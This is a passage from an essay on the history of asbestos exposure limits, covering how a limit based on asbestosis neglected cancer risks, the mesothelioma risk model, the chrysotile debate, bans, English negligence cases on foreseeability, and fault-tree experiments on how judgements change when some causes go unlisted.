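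The masking claim has better support for lung cancer. In 1972 Berry still said that the added risk of lung cancer occurred mainly in people with asbestosis, so a limit based on asbestosis seemed to cover most of that risk. He did not extend the argument to mesothelioma, whose relation to asbestosis he called uncertain. The theory that lung cancer was a complication of scarring may therefore have made people too confident that the limit protected against it, but the theory cannot explain the decision to leave out mesothelioma.

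The United States also focused on asbestosis. When NIOSH recommended a limit of 2 f/ml in 1972, it said it believed this would prevent asbestosis, but acknowledged that it would not prevent cancer. The US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), initially allowed 5 f/ml and did not lower the limit to 2 f/ml until July 1976.

The British government also set a stricter limit for blue asbestos, the fibre that doctors most strongly associated with mesothelioma. Its guidance on the Asbestos Regulations 1969, which took effect in May 1970, extended the limit of 2 f/ml to brown asbestos but set a limit of 0.2 f/ml for blue. The officials had no better figures for cancer than the society had, but they still made a rough allowance for it, which shows that this was possible.

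White and brown asbestos got no such allowance. NIOSH says that the British standard required no action below 2 f/ml, so factories did not have to act against a carcinogen until dust reached a level calculated to prevent crackles. The official advice may have been stricter. In Hansard (1979), a minister told MPs that employers should reduce exposure to the minimum reasonably practicable, and that for white asbestos it should never exceed 2 f/ml averaged over four hours.

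### The limit and asbestosis

Within a few years, there were doubts that the limit protected workers against asbestosis. In December 1970, X-rays at the Rochdale factory showed scarring in 41 of the 303 men who had worked there for 10 to 29 years, or 14 per cent. The company had reported X-ray signs of asbestos disease in only 8 of the society's 290 men, or about 3 per cent. Different doctors may have read the films differently, and the later survey may have covered more of the dusty jobs, but a fivefold difference is hard to dismiss. S. Holmes of Turner Brothers, who had helped provide the original data, said in 1972 that they were inadequate for setting a standard to prevent asbestosis.

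A later study of men who had started at the factory after 1950 found that about 6.6 per cent had possible asbestosis after an average of 16 years, at an average exposure of 5 f/ml. Even if they had all worked there throughout, their average dose would have been only about 80 fibre-years. The society had expected fewer than one man in a hundred to have even crackles at that dose. Within three to five years, the official medical panel had certified asbestosis in half of the men classed as possible cases.

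In 1978 Julian Peto reanalysed the risk and gave evidence to a government inquiry. He thought the society had probably underestimated the danger of low exposures. He also thought accurate data for levels below 2 f/ml would not be available for the foreseeable future, so regulators would have to rely on data from men exposed to higher levels. Peto proposed that they provisionally assume that cancer deaths were proportional to dust exposure. For example, if 10 f/ml over a working life caused lung cancer in 15 men out of 100, 2 f/ml would cause it in three.

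Peto applied this assumption to asbestosis as well and calculated that about 10 per cent of male asbestos workers might eventually die of an asbestos disease after 50 years at 2 f/ml. The figure covered deaths from all the asbestos diseases together, although Gee and Greenberg describe it as one worker in ten getting asbestosis. Peto thought it might be reasonable to suppose a safe threshold for deaths from asbestosis. If so, cancer would cause most of the deaths at low doses, and the society had based its limit on the disease least likely to kill workers whose exposure stayed within it.

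Peto's estimate was uncertain too. It rested on small numbers of deaths in one factory, nearly all among men who had started more than 20 years earlier, when there were few reliable measurements of dust. Rochdale had also used a substantial amount of blue asbestos alongside the white, and blue asbestos, which the 2 f/ml limit did not cover, may have caused some of the mesotheliomas. The estimate could well be two or three times too high or too low. Even a third of it, however, would mean about 3 per cent of workers dying, whereas the society had been willing to accept crackles in the lungs of 1 per cent.

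### The Simpson committee and later limits

The inquiry was the Advisory Committee on Asbestos, usually called the Simpson committee after its chairman. The government had appointed it in 1976, after the Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised inspectors at Acre Mill. In 1979 the committee recommended separate limits for white and brown asbestos, a ban on blue, a ban on spraying asbestos as insulation, and licences for contractors who removed it. Gee and Greenberg point out that the industry had already withdrawn blue asbestos and that spraying had largely stopped, so the two bans changed little.

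The government was slow to act on the report. In 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast *Alice, a Fight for Life*, a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working at Acre Mill for a few months. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. According to Gee and Greenberg, the government responded to the documentary by carrying out Simpson's recommendations and then, in 1984, reducing the limits further.

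| | White asbestos (f/ml) | Brown asbestos (f/ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the 1969 regulations | 2 | 2 |
| Simpson committee's recommendation, 1979 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Limits from 1984 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Present British limit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The name of the limits also changed, from "hygiene standards" in the 1976 guidance to "control limits" in the revised version, the Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos control limits and measurement of airborne dust concentrations* (1983). A hygiene standard sounds like a level at which the air is clean enough, whereas a control limit is only a maximum.

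American limits fell for similar reasons. OSHA (1983) issued an emergency standard of 0.5 f/ml because it considered workers at the existing limit of 2 f/ml to be in "grave danger". After hearings that produced more than 55,000 pages of testimony and comments, the agency adopted a limit of 0.2 f/ml in 1986. By then regulators had stopped looking for a concentration that would protect everyone, and OSHA acknowledged in the new rule that workers exposed at 0.2 f/ml would still face a significant risk.

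### Why brief early exposure matters

By then they had a formula for mesothelioma. In 1982 Peto, Herbert Seidman and Selikoff used deaths among American and Canadian insulation workers, in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, to show how steeply the risk rises with time since first exposure. Regulators later used the model in this form:

yearly death rate = K × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

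f is the concentration in f/ml, t is the number of years since exposure began, and d is the number of years exposure lasted. K is a constant for how dangerous the fibre is. The full formula applies when t is greater than 10 + d. When t is between 10 and 10 + d, the second cube is omitted, and in the first ten years the rate is zero.

The cubes come from adding up the effects of each year of exposure. Each year adds a risk that starts after a delay of ten years and grows with the square of the time since then. A year of exposure long ago therefore adds more to the current risk than a recent one. After 40 years the square is about 30 × 30, or 900, compared with about 20 × 20, or 400, after 30 years.

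Suppose that K is 10⁻⁸, roughly the value that American regulators used in the 1980s, and that a man works in air at the 1968 limit of 2 f/ml for five years. Forty years after he started, the sum in brackets is 30³ − 25³, or 11,375. Multiplying by 2 and by K gives a yearly death rate of about 23 per 100,000. The same calculation for other periods gives:

| Time worked at 2 f/ml | Dose (fibre-years) | Yearly death rate 40 years after starting, per 100,000 |
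|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 5 |
| 5 years | 10 | 23 |
| 40 years | 80 | 54 |

The man who left after five years has breathed an eighth as much dust as the one who stayed for forty, yet his risk is more than two-fifths as high. Under the society's method, his 10 fibre-years would be a tenth of the acceptable lifetime dose. Measuring exposure in fibre-years makes sense for asbestosis, where total dust seems to matter most, but it leaves out when the person breathed the dust, which matters for mesothelioma. This supports a modest version of the masking claim, because people described exposure in a unit that suited the disease they already understood.

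Age at first exposure matters for the same reason. If one person works at 2 f/ml from the age of 20 to 25 and another from 45 to 50, they receive the same dose, but at 75 the first has a yearly risk of about 54 per 100,000 and the second about 9. In this model both are equally sensitive to asbestos, but the cancer has 25 more years to develop in the first. The extra time also helps to explain why Wagner and Newhouse found so many patients who had been exposed to the dust as children.

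Adding up the yearly rates gives a rough lifetime risk. Someone who starts at 20 and works at 2 f/ml for 50 years has about a 3 per cent chance of dying of mesothelioma by 80, ignoring other causes of death. Leaving after five years reduces that to about 1 per cent. The society had accepted a 1 per cent risk of crackles after a full working life, but on these figures five years of work could carry a similar risk of a fatal cancer.

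These percentages depend on K, the least certain part of the formula. K reflects both real differences between fibres and errors in old dust measurements. If some researchers are right about how much less dangerous white asbestos is, 10⁻⁸ is too high for the pure form. Few workers had been followed for 50 years or more when Peto and his colleagues devised the model, so its predictions for old age were partly guesswork. Comparisons of short with long exposure, or early with late, are more reliable because K is the same in both cases.

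### Is there a safe dose?

In the 1970s some epidemiologists thought that asbestos caused lung cancer only above a threshold of exposure. J. C. McDonald, who studied Quebec's miners, reported in 1973 that the risk was essentially confined to men with high cumulative exposures, above 200 on an index that multiplied the dust particle count by years of exposure. Philip Enterline and colleagues found no clear relation between dose and respiratory cancer below 125 on the same index.

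Marvin Schneiderman replied in 1974 that neither study was evidence of a safe dose. As NIOSH summarises his argument, every one of Enterline's dose groups had more deaths than expected. The excess was statistically significant in one of the three lowest-dose groups and small enough to be due to chance in the other two. McDonald had not given expected numbers for each of his groups, so readers could not tell what counted as an excess.

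The disagreement is about what to infer when a small group shows no clear excess. Berry had shown that such results can never establish a threshold, because even if none of 1,000 workers falls ill, the true risk could still be nearly 3 in 1,000, or nearly 300 people in a workforce of 100,000. He added that each person might have their own threshold, and that if some were very low, no dose above zero would be safe for everyone.

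This argument does not rule out a threshold. If the body can deal with small numbers of fibres, assuming that risk is proportional to dose could greatly exaggerate the danger of tiny exposures. But studies of low or brief exposure have not been reassuring. Among people who had worked with brown asbestos for three months or less, Selikoff found nearly four times the expected number of lung cancers. In experiments by Wagner and colleagues, two rats developed mesothelioma after breathing asbestos for a single day. Both results come from short exposure to heavy dust, so they do not establish the risk from long exposure to light dust, or from a thousandth of the dose.

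Most regulators have chosen to be cautious. NFA's *Asbestos scientific basis for setting a health based occupational exposure limit* (2019), by a working group at Denmark's research centre for the working environment, recommends assuming a linear relationship between dose and risk, without a threshold, unless someone clearly demonstrates one. This puts the burden of proof on those who say that a dose is safe. In 1968 the burden in effect fell on those who thought that 2 f/ml might cause cancer, because the society could include the risk only if they supplied a figure.

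### How dangerous is white asbestos?

The argument about white asbestos is mainly over how much less dangerous it is than the other kinds. In 2000 John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton, statisticians at the Health and Safety Executive, compared studies of workers whose exposure could be estimated. They concluded that the risk of mesothelioma from the same exposure was about 100 times as high for brown asbestos as for white, and 500 times as high for blue. For lung cancer the difference was much smaller, between 10 and 50 times, and the studies of white asbestos gave inconsistent results.

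In *Health risk of chrysotile revisited*, Bernstein (2013) gives a plausible biological explanation. He writes that acid in the cells that clean the lungs breaks white asbestos into short pieces, while the other kinds persist. He argues that long white fibres clear quickly and do not reach the lining of the chest.

Animal experiments support part of this. Rats that inhaled white asbestos had much less dust in their lungs than rats that inhaled the other kinds, according to NIOSH. But they still developed cancer, which suggests that fibres can do harm before they disappear. When researchers injected asbestos directly into the chest, mesotheliomas developed in 61 per cent of rats given blue asbestos, 36 per cent of those given brown, and 19 to 30 per cent of those given white. The difference between the types is far smaller than in people. Injection puts the fibres straight into the place where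 the tumour grows, so we would expect a smaller difference if clearing the fibres partly protects people.

Lemen (2004) argues that white asbestos meets all nine of the statistician Austin Bradford Hill's criteria for judging whether something causes a disease. This is compatible with Hodgson and Darnton's ratios, which imply that white asbestos is a weak cause of mesothelioma. Lemen also says that white asbestos makes up more than 95 per cent of current use. If it is a hundredth as dangerous as brown but people use a hundred times as much of it, the number of mesotheliomas could be similar.

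Focusing on mesothelioma can also make white asbestos look safer than it is. In the pooled studies that the Health and Safety Executive cites, workers exposed to white asbestos had far more excess lung cancers than mesotheliomas. A regulator who considered only mesothelioma would have missed about nine-tenths of these cancers, a mistake very similar to the society's when it considered only asbestosis.

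The dispute continues because money and law depend on it. In *The ABCs of Asbestos Risk Assessment*, Mirer says that "ABC" stands for "Anything but Chrysotile", which he calls the central theme of the industry's response. He sees little new in the science since the mid-1990s. On the other side, IERF's *Necessary Considerations for a Science-Based Risk Evaluation of Asbestos Fiber Types* (2026), a submission to the US Environmental Protection Agency, argues that some of the minerals differ in risk by orders of magnitude. Hodgson and Darnton's figures for mesothelioma support this, but that does not mean chrysotile, or white asbestos, is safe to use.

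### "Controlled use" and the bans

Producers of white asbestos argued that countries could keep using it if they controlled the dust. France rejected this and banned all forms of asbestos in 1997, with temporary exceptions where no safer substitute existed. Canada, then a major producer, complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled for France in September 2000. Its Appellate Body upheld the ban in early 2001.

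According to Gee and Greenberg's summary of the ruling, controlled use was not a reasonable alternative to a ban, because nobody had shown that it was effective and the remaining risk to workers would still be significant. The Appellate Body also said that a country need not quantify a risk, and may base its health policy on a respected scientific opinion held by a minority. Under that rule, a government in 1968 could have restricted asbestos because of cancer without waiting for the figures that the society lacked.

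The practical objection to controlled use is that a factory's ventilation protects only the people in the factory. Someone will eventually drill, saw or demolish the asbestos board made there, perhaps 40 years later and without knowing it contains asbestos. A dust limit can still apply to that person, but an inspector is unlikely to be there to measure the dust. Supporters of controlled use reply that dense products such as asbestos cement release little dust in normal use. This argument is stronger for cement than for insulation, but it is much weaker when someone cuts the cement with a power saw.

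Britain adopted a ban on all asbestos in 1998, and it took effect the following year. EU countries had until 2005 to ban it. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented some 34,000 cases of disease. Greenpeace had an interest in a high number, and substitutes were not available for every use in 1965, but the estimate gives some idea of how much harm the delay may have done. More than 50 countries now ban asbestos. Others, including Russia and Kazakhstan, still mine white asbestos.

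A ban does not remove the asbestos already in buildings, so dust limits still matter. Britain's is 0.1 f/ml over four hours, a twentieth of the 1968 figure, and the American limit is also 0.1. The EU has required 0.01 f/ml since December 2025, and by the end of 2029 its members must count fibres with electron microscopes, which show many that ordinary microscopes do not. BOHS, the society that had recommended 2 f/ml, commented while the EU was considering the change. Its *Response to European Chemical Agency (ECHA) Occupational Exposure limits for Asbestos* (2021) questioned the evidence on risk and whether every kind of fibre needed the same limit.

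Britain's asbestos industry has gone, but the Health and Safety Executive estimates that asbestos diseases still kill around 5,000 people a year in Great Britain, more than 2,000 of them through mesothelioma. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide. Many of the people now dying in Britain first breathed the dust in the 1960s and 1970s, some of them while the limit was 2 f/ml, though the statistics do not show how many of their employers kept to it.

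## What English courts decided about foreseeing mesothelioma

When a worker died of mesothelioma from dust he had breathed before anyone in Britain knew of the danger, his family could win damages only if a judge found the employer at fault anyway. Most of these claims are for negligence, so the claimant must show that the employer failed to take reasonable care against a risk he should have foreseen, and that this failure caused the harm. What a reasonable and prudent employer would have foreseen at the time matters more than what the employer actually foresaw.

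The 1968 case *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* gives the standard statement of the test. Employers must give positive thought to their workers' safety, keep reasonably up to date, and weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost and trouble of preventing it. They may usually follow established practice unless it is clearly bad. In a 1984 case about deafness among shipyard workers, Mr Justice Mustill added that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow".

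In the joined appeals of *White* and *Cuthbert*, the Court of Appeal (2024) confirmed that the employer need only have been able to foresee a risk of some personal injury, not the particular disease. An employer who should have foreseen asbestosis can therefore be liable for mesothelioma. Cases are harder when the worker breathed too little dust for anyone to have expected asbestosis.

### Shell's marine engineers

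Peter Dawson was an engineer on Shell tankers from 1951 to 1957, and James Jeromson from 1957 to 1961. Both died of mesothelioma in the 1990s, and in 2000 the High Court decided their widows' claims in *Jeromson v Shell Tankers*. The judge, Raymond Machell, wrote that the known risk when the men were working was "not mesothelioma, but asbestosis", so he had to decide whether their work could have exposed them to enough dust to make asbestosis foreseeable.

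The evidence was 40 to 50 years old and sometimes contradictory. One of Shell's witnesses had written that an engineer was unlikely to remove asbestos for a repair more than once in three months. In court he said minor leaks alone required it two or three times a week. Machell found that engineers often knocked the lagging off leaking joints with a hammer and chisel. Most of these jobs took minutes, but a burst pipe or a spell in dry dock could mean hours in much thicker dust. Nobody could measure the dust at the time, but Machell thought it had probably exceeded even the limits the government published in 1960.

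Shell lost. The Chief Inspector of Factories had called asbestos dust "highly dangerous" in his report for 1938, and his report for 1949 had warned about new uses on ships. Warnings, respirators, ventilation and damping down the dust were cheap precautions. Machell added that if Shell could not see the risk for itself, it should at least have asked the Factory Inspectorate, which had advised shipbuilders in 1945 to protect even temporary workers. He accepted that Shell might have been alone in taking precautions, but considered this a criticism of industry as a whole.

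The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2001. Allen's *Personal injury law* describes the issue as whether "intermittent heavy exposure" before 1960 carried a foreseeable risk. The word "heavy" matters because Machell had said he would have decided differently if the exposure had been limited or occasional.

Machell decided differently about Dawson's earlier employer, the Cherry Tree Machine Company. As an apprentice in the late 1940s, Dawson had mixed a couple of handfuls of asbestos with water about once a week, to seal steam presses. Machell found that this was not negligent by the standards of the day. But the 1931 regulations required an exhaust draught for mixing asbestos, and a weekly job was too regular for the exemption covering occasional work. Cherry Tree had to pay 20 per cent of the £113,356 damages, and Shell the rest. Dawson's widow could therefore claim for mesothelioma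 under a rule written to prevent asbestosis, without proving that the company could have foreseen any injury.

A later case concerned a shipyard worker's wife, Mrs Maguire, who breathed dust from her husband's work clothes between 1961 and 1965 and developed mesothelioma. The shipbuilder, Harland and Wolff, admitted that it had negligently exposed her husband. In 2005 the Court of Appeal rejected the claim over her illness by two to one, because nobody inside or outside the industry had identified a risk to families by the time her exposure ended. Newhouse and Thompson's study of the London patients appeared just afterwards, in October 1965.

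### The 1970 guidance

In March 1970 the government issued Technical Data Note 13, which applied the British Occupational Hygiene Society's limit of 2 f/ml to white and brown asbestos and set a limit of 0.2 f/ml for blue. Factory inspectors would not enforce the main provisions of the new regulations when concentrations of white or brown asbestos were below 2 f/ml.

Employers' lawyers saw the note as evidence of what people had thought safe. They argued that if inspectors who already knew about mesothelioma tolerated 2 f/ml in 1970, an ordinary employer could hardly have been expected to worry about less. The argument succeeded in *Williams v University of Birmingham* (2011). Williams had spent 52 to 78 hours in a university tunnel in 1974, doing experiments on the speed of light. The air there contained 0.1 to 0.2 f/ml. The Court of Appeal called the note the best guide to acceptable exposure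 at the time, and the claim failed.

*Bussey v Anglia Heating* (2018) limited this argument. Bussey had cut asbestos cement pipes with a hacksaw between 1965 and 1968. The trial judge found that his exposure had not exceeded the levels in the note, and thought that *Williams* obliged him to dismiss the claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case back for a new decision. Lord Justice Jackson said the note set the levels at which inspectors would prosecute after May 1970. He considered it relevant evidence but not a "bright line" between safe and dangerous exposure, especially for earlier years.

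Lord Justice Underhill instead proposed asking whether the employer should have known that the worker's exposure carried a significant risk of asbestos-related injury and, if so, whether it took proper precautions. By "significant" he meant only that the risk was not fanciful, so even a very small real risk of a fatal disease would count. An employer could still succeed on the first question by showing that it had been reasonable to believe that there was a safe level of exposure and that the worker was below it.

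The High Court (2023) applied this test in *Dean v Armstrong Oiler*. Philip Dean was a foreman at a factory in York. From about 1965 to 1972, he brushed against the unprotected lagging of an outdoor boiler three or four times a week and then beat the dust off his coat. The judge accepted an estimate of about 50 f/ml for the seconds that the dust was in the air. At that concentration, 2.4 seconds of exposure reaches the note's limit for blue asbestos, averaged over ten minutes, and 24 seconds reaches the limit for the other kinds. The lagging was probably brown asbestos, but the firm had never checked, and the judge said it should have assumed the worst. Covering the boiler would have eliminated the exposure.

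Dean's widow won £200,000, a sum the parties had agreed. The judge gave the note little weight because the firm could not have known about it in the 1960s. That reason covers only part of Dean's exposure, since he went on breathing the dust for about two years after the note appeared. The judge's stronger point was that there was no evidence the firm had assessed the risk by the note's standard or any other.

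### White and Cuthbert

Thomas White and Derek Cuthbert were exposed to asbestos dust at work in the 1950s. White was a junior technician at a Liverpool hospital from 1949 to 1960, where soft asbestos mats under the Bunsen burners shed a little dust when people moved or dropped them. The judge estimated that he was exposed for no more than 12 minutes a day, on about three-quarters of his working days. Cuthbert was a labourer on a school building site in Cheshunt between about 1956 and 1959. He was sometimes near carpenters cutting asbestos boards, and sometimes swept up. Both men developed mesothelioma in their eighties, and both families lost their claims at trial.

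On the days White was exposed, he breathed an average of between 0.02 and 0.05 f/ml. The limit the government published in 1960 was equivalent to roughly 30 f/ml, at least 600 times as much. His total dose was at most 0.4 fibre-years, while the hygiene society later accepted 100. Even so, the doctors on both sides agreed that his exposure had raised his risk of mesothelioma by a medically significant amount. With the formula and constant from the previous section, the higher estimate gives roughly a one in 1,400 chance of dying of mesothelioma by 87, ignoring other causes of death. A risk like that would probably have counted as significant under Underhill's test if the hospital had known of it.

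The families relied on a statement that Mr Justice Buxton made in the 1995 case *Owen v IMI Yorkshire Copper Tube* and that Machell had also adopted. Buxton thought that by 1951 the dangers of asbestos were well enough known, and their extent uncertain enough, for employers to have a duty to reduce exposure as much as possible. On this view, a hospital that knew asbestos could kill but did not know how much exposure was safe should have got rid of the mats.

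The Court of Appeal rejected this and dismissed both appeals. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith reviewed the publications the parties considered important and found no sign that employers, doctors or inspectors before the 1960s had recognised a danger well below the levels thought to cause asbestosis or lung cancer. When officials called asbestos dangerous, they meant in the amounts that caused those diseases. In his view, a risk at lower levels was not foreseeable just because nobody had ruled it out.

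Stuart-Smith and Lady Justice Hale, who gave the leading judgment in the *Jeromson* appeal, read Merewether and Price's 1930 report differently. Hale thought any careful reader would have seen that the effect of much lower exposures was unknown. Stuart-Smith pointed to the threshold that Merewether and Price had inferred, and to the "dust datum" based on it. Both judges are partly right, because there was some evidence for a threshold but little for where it lay, and the committee that adopted the datum called it provisional. That uncertainty helps someone who worked in nearly as much dust as a spinner much more than it helps White, whose exposure was tiny by comparison.

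A 1967 memo from the Department of Education and Science gives Stuart-Smith's view some support. The department told schools that their use of asbestos created little if any risk of asbestosis or lung cancer, but that because of mesothelioma they should still keep dust to a minimum and use hard mats instead of soft ones. White had needed this precaution, and the department's reason for it was a disease that nobody in the hospital could have been expected to know about in the 1950s.

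In June 2024 the justices refused to hear either case, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2024). They refused Cuthbert's on the ground that it raised no arguable point of law. Such refusals do not create a precedent, as the UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2025) explains. In *Court of Appeal clarifies legal test of reasonable foreseeability in mesothelioma claims*, the law firm CMS expects the Court of Appeal's judgment to make some claims harder to win and to please employers and insurers.

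A more recent dispute, *Johnstone v Fawcett's Garages* (2025), was about whether an exposure had increased the risk enough to matter, not what the employer could foresee. The Court of Appeal found for the garage, and the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal further in October 2025. Weightmans, the firm that defended the claim, says in *Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal in key mesothelioma case* (2025) that there is still no single court-approved method of measuring the increase.

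### Did attention to asbestosis mislead these employers?

At first sight, *White* and *Cuthbert* seem to strongly support the masking claim, that knowledge of one harm created false confidence about another. The court found that people had understood warnings about asbestos as warnings about the doses that cause asbestosis, and believed smaller doses were safe.

But the court was reconstructing what a reasonable employer would have believed, and the actual employers seem to have thought little about the risk. Machell said that Shell had not given its engineers' exposure a second thought. The hospital did not claim to have taken any precautions, and there was no evidence that Dean's firm had considered the risk. An employer who never thought about asbestos dust cannot have been reassured by a limit based on asbestosis. The inspectors and doctors who published the limits are more likely to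 have had false confidence in them, but these cases were not about their conduct.

The judges also did not need to know why nobody had recognised the danger of small doses. Mesothelioma is rare and develops long after exposure, so that danger might have gone unrecognised even if asbestosis had never existed. Without asbestosis, the widows who sued Shell would have had a much weaker claim, because the known risk of that disease made their husbands' exposure negligent.

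### Two principles and the gap between them

The cases rest on two principles that seem to conflict. Foreseeing some injury is enough, even if a different one occurs, but courts judge employers by the knowledge and guidance of their time. Underhill, who sat in both *Bussey* and *White*, explained how the two principles fit together. In his view, it mattered that mesothelioma can follow from much smaller exposures than the diseases the employers knew about, but not that they were ignorant of mesothelioma as such.

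Suppose again that asbestosis takes 50 units of dust and mesothelioma only 5. A worker who breathes 60 units and gets mesothelioma can recover damages, because the employer should have prevented a dose that size anyway. A worker who breathes 10 units and gets the same cancer recovers nothing if nobody knew that 10 units could hurt him. This is the same gap that a dust limit leaves when regulators base it on asbestosis. (Real cases are less tidy, since judges have only a rough idea of the dose and nobody knew exactly where the line was.)

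The first principle seems fair when the precautions required against the known harm would also have prevented the unknown one. Shell should have provided respirators because of the risk of asbestosis, and the fact that the men died of another disease does not excuse its failure to do so. The principle also means the family does not have to prove that anyone had thought of the disease that caused the death. One objection is that the damage can be out of proportion to the fault. Machell acknowledged that the risk of asbestosis over these two men's service might have been small, yet Shell had to pay for two deaths. I think the objection is fairly weak here, because asbestosis could also kill and the precautions cost little.

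A more serious problem is that the principle protects people only where some harm is already known. If nobody had yet discovered asbestosis, Shell could have exposed its engineers to the same dust without being negligent. Employers would therefore face less liability for using a badly studied material than a well-studied one, which is the wrong incentive. The duty to keep up to date reduces the problem, but it mostly requires employers to read existing research, not to do their own.

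The main argument for the second principle is that people can act only on what they know or could find out. Nobody can prove that a tiny dose of every dust, solvent and metal in a workplace is harmless. If employers had to reduce exposure as far as possible whenever a risk had not been ruled out, they could not decide what to deal with first, and might spend money on imaginary dangers while neglecting real ones. Official guidance matters too, because a small firm cannot repeat the work of a national inspectorate.

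However, guidance can deal carefully with one disease and leave out another. The limit published in 1960 was the old American one for asbestosis. It is good evidence that officials tolerated a lot of dust, but poor evidence that anyone had checked whether the dust was safe in other respects. An employer who read only the figures would have missed the government's warning in 1961 that they were not fine lines between safe and dangerous concentrations, and that factories should keep contamination as low as practicable.

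Buxton's rule is more attractive if it applies only to materials already known to kill at higher doses, and only where the precaution is cheap. Asbestos mats in a laboratory would probably qualify. This version would not require employers to investigate every substance, and if the precaution proved unnecessary, the employer would only have bought a few hard mats. But it would still have required the hospital to do more than the experts of the day recommended, and courts would have to decide, decades later, which precautions counted as cheap.

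A duty to seek advice is a milder alternative, but it protects workers only if the adviser knows more than the employer. Shell's ignorance was institutional, because the Factory Inspectorate knew about the danger on ships and would probably have recommended respirators. The judge in White's case thought an adviser in the 1950s would probably have told the hospital not to worry. He relied on the hospital's expert, whose evidence was unopposed because White's family had served no expert report on exposure. If the expert was right, the ignorance was societal, and seeking advice would not have saved White.

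Parliament had tried another approach in the Factories Act 1937, which required practicable protection against a substantial quantity of "dust of any kind", harmful or not. The Chief Inspector praised this in his 1938 report because dust that seemed harmless then might look different after more research. This rule deals with unconceived harms better than either principle, since nobody has to foresee them. But it covers only "substantial" dust, and mesothelioma can come from much less. Machell held that Dawson's dust at Cherry Tree was not substantial, and in *Dean* the High Court said the same of a brief cloud, under the similar wording of the 1961 Act.

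### Legal fault and moral responsibility

The hospital won, but the court had to decide only whether it had been negligent as White's employer. The court was not asked whether manufacturers should have studied small exposures or whether inspectors should have set lower limits. Its ruling therefore leaves open whether anyone was morally responsible for his death. An asbestos company that heard about mesothelioma from Wagner in 1958 and kept quiet is in a very different moral position from a hospital that bought Bunsen burner mats.

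The law also treats some morally different employers alike. A hospital that asks an expert about its mats and is told not to worry is not liable, and neither is one that never asks but would have been told the same. The second hospital took less care of its staff and was lucky that asking would have made no difference. Luck also affects employers who are at fault. A shipping company that neglected its engineers as badly as Shell did would owe no damages for mesothelioma if none of them happened to develop it.

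The trial judge found that White's work had materially increased his risk of mesothelioma, yet his family received no damages. Someone could accept that the hospital behaved reasonably and still think that it, or the state, owed the family something. Cuthbert had applied for a form of state support, industrial disablement benefit, which does not require proof that an employer was at fault.

In 1973 a factory inspector, S. G. Luxon, wrote that an employer who kept below the recommended limit could be said to have fulfilled his "legal and moral obligation", and he described Technical Data Note 13 as in effect setting such limits for asbestos. He may have described fairly what inspectors would enforce, but the hygiene society had never claimed that 2 f/ml would prevent cancer. An employer who knew this and could easily have reduced the dust further had a moral reason to do so, even if the level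 was already 1 f/ml.

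## Studies of how attention to known hazards affects judgement of unknown ones

The history of asbestos is a single case, so it cannot show whether people generally become too confident about unknown hazards once they are thinking about a known one. The most direct evidence comes from a psychological experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which gave people lists of reasons why a car might fail to start but left some of the main reasons off some of the lists.

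### Why a car won't start

A fault tree is a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. Engineers use fault trees for technologies too new to have much of an accident record, as nuclear power was in the 1970s. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the researchers had reported earlier, which used a fault tree for a car that would not start. The full tree had six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by this failure and to say how many of the delays each branch caused.

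One group of 93 students saw the full tree. A second group of 29 saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief (such as vandalism), and a third group of 26 saw one without the branches for the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. The table shows each group's average answers, rounded.

| Cause | Full tree | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | not shown |
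| Starting system | 20 | not shown | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14 | not shown | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5 | not shown | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| "All other problems" if nothing was forgotten | 8 | 47 | 61 |

The last row adds the missing branches back in. People who could see the branches hidden from the second group assigned them 20, 14 and 5 delays, which makes 47 with the 8 they put in "other". The students in the second group put only 14 in "other" and spread the rest over the causes they could see. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. This result comes closest to the strongest version of the masking claim, because leaving out some causes made the whole problem seem smaller.

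The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting system, ignition and mischief. The second group assigned about 22 delays to "all other problems" when it should have assigned 44.

Slovic and colleagues' figures show that the mechanics allowed for the omissions considerably better than the students did, although the researchers call the mechanics almost as insensitive to them as ordinary people. The missing branches accounted for 38 delays in the mechanics' full tree, and the "other" category rose by about 16 when those branches were removed, so the mechanics made up for roughly two-fifths of what was missing. The students who saw the same shortened tree made up for about a sixth. With so few mechanics, some of this difference may be due to chance.

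The "correct" answers in the last row are based on other people's guesses, not garage records. Seeing mischief on a list may have led the first group to overestimate it. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on the causes listed for them, but it does not show which list produces the more accurate estimate.

### Support theory

In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however we describe it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events instead. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

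P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) is the support for A. The important assumption is that a general description usually has less support than its parts have when someone lists them separately. "Engine trouble" has less than the combined support for a blocked fuel line, a dead spark plug and a broken belt. Spelling out the parts, which the theory calls unpacking, makes the event seem more likely, and unpacking the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

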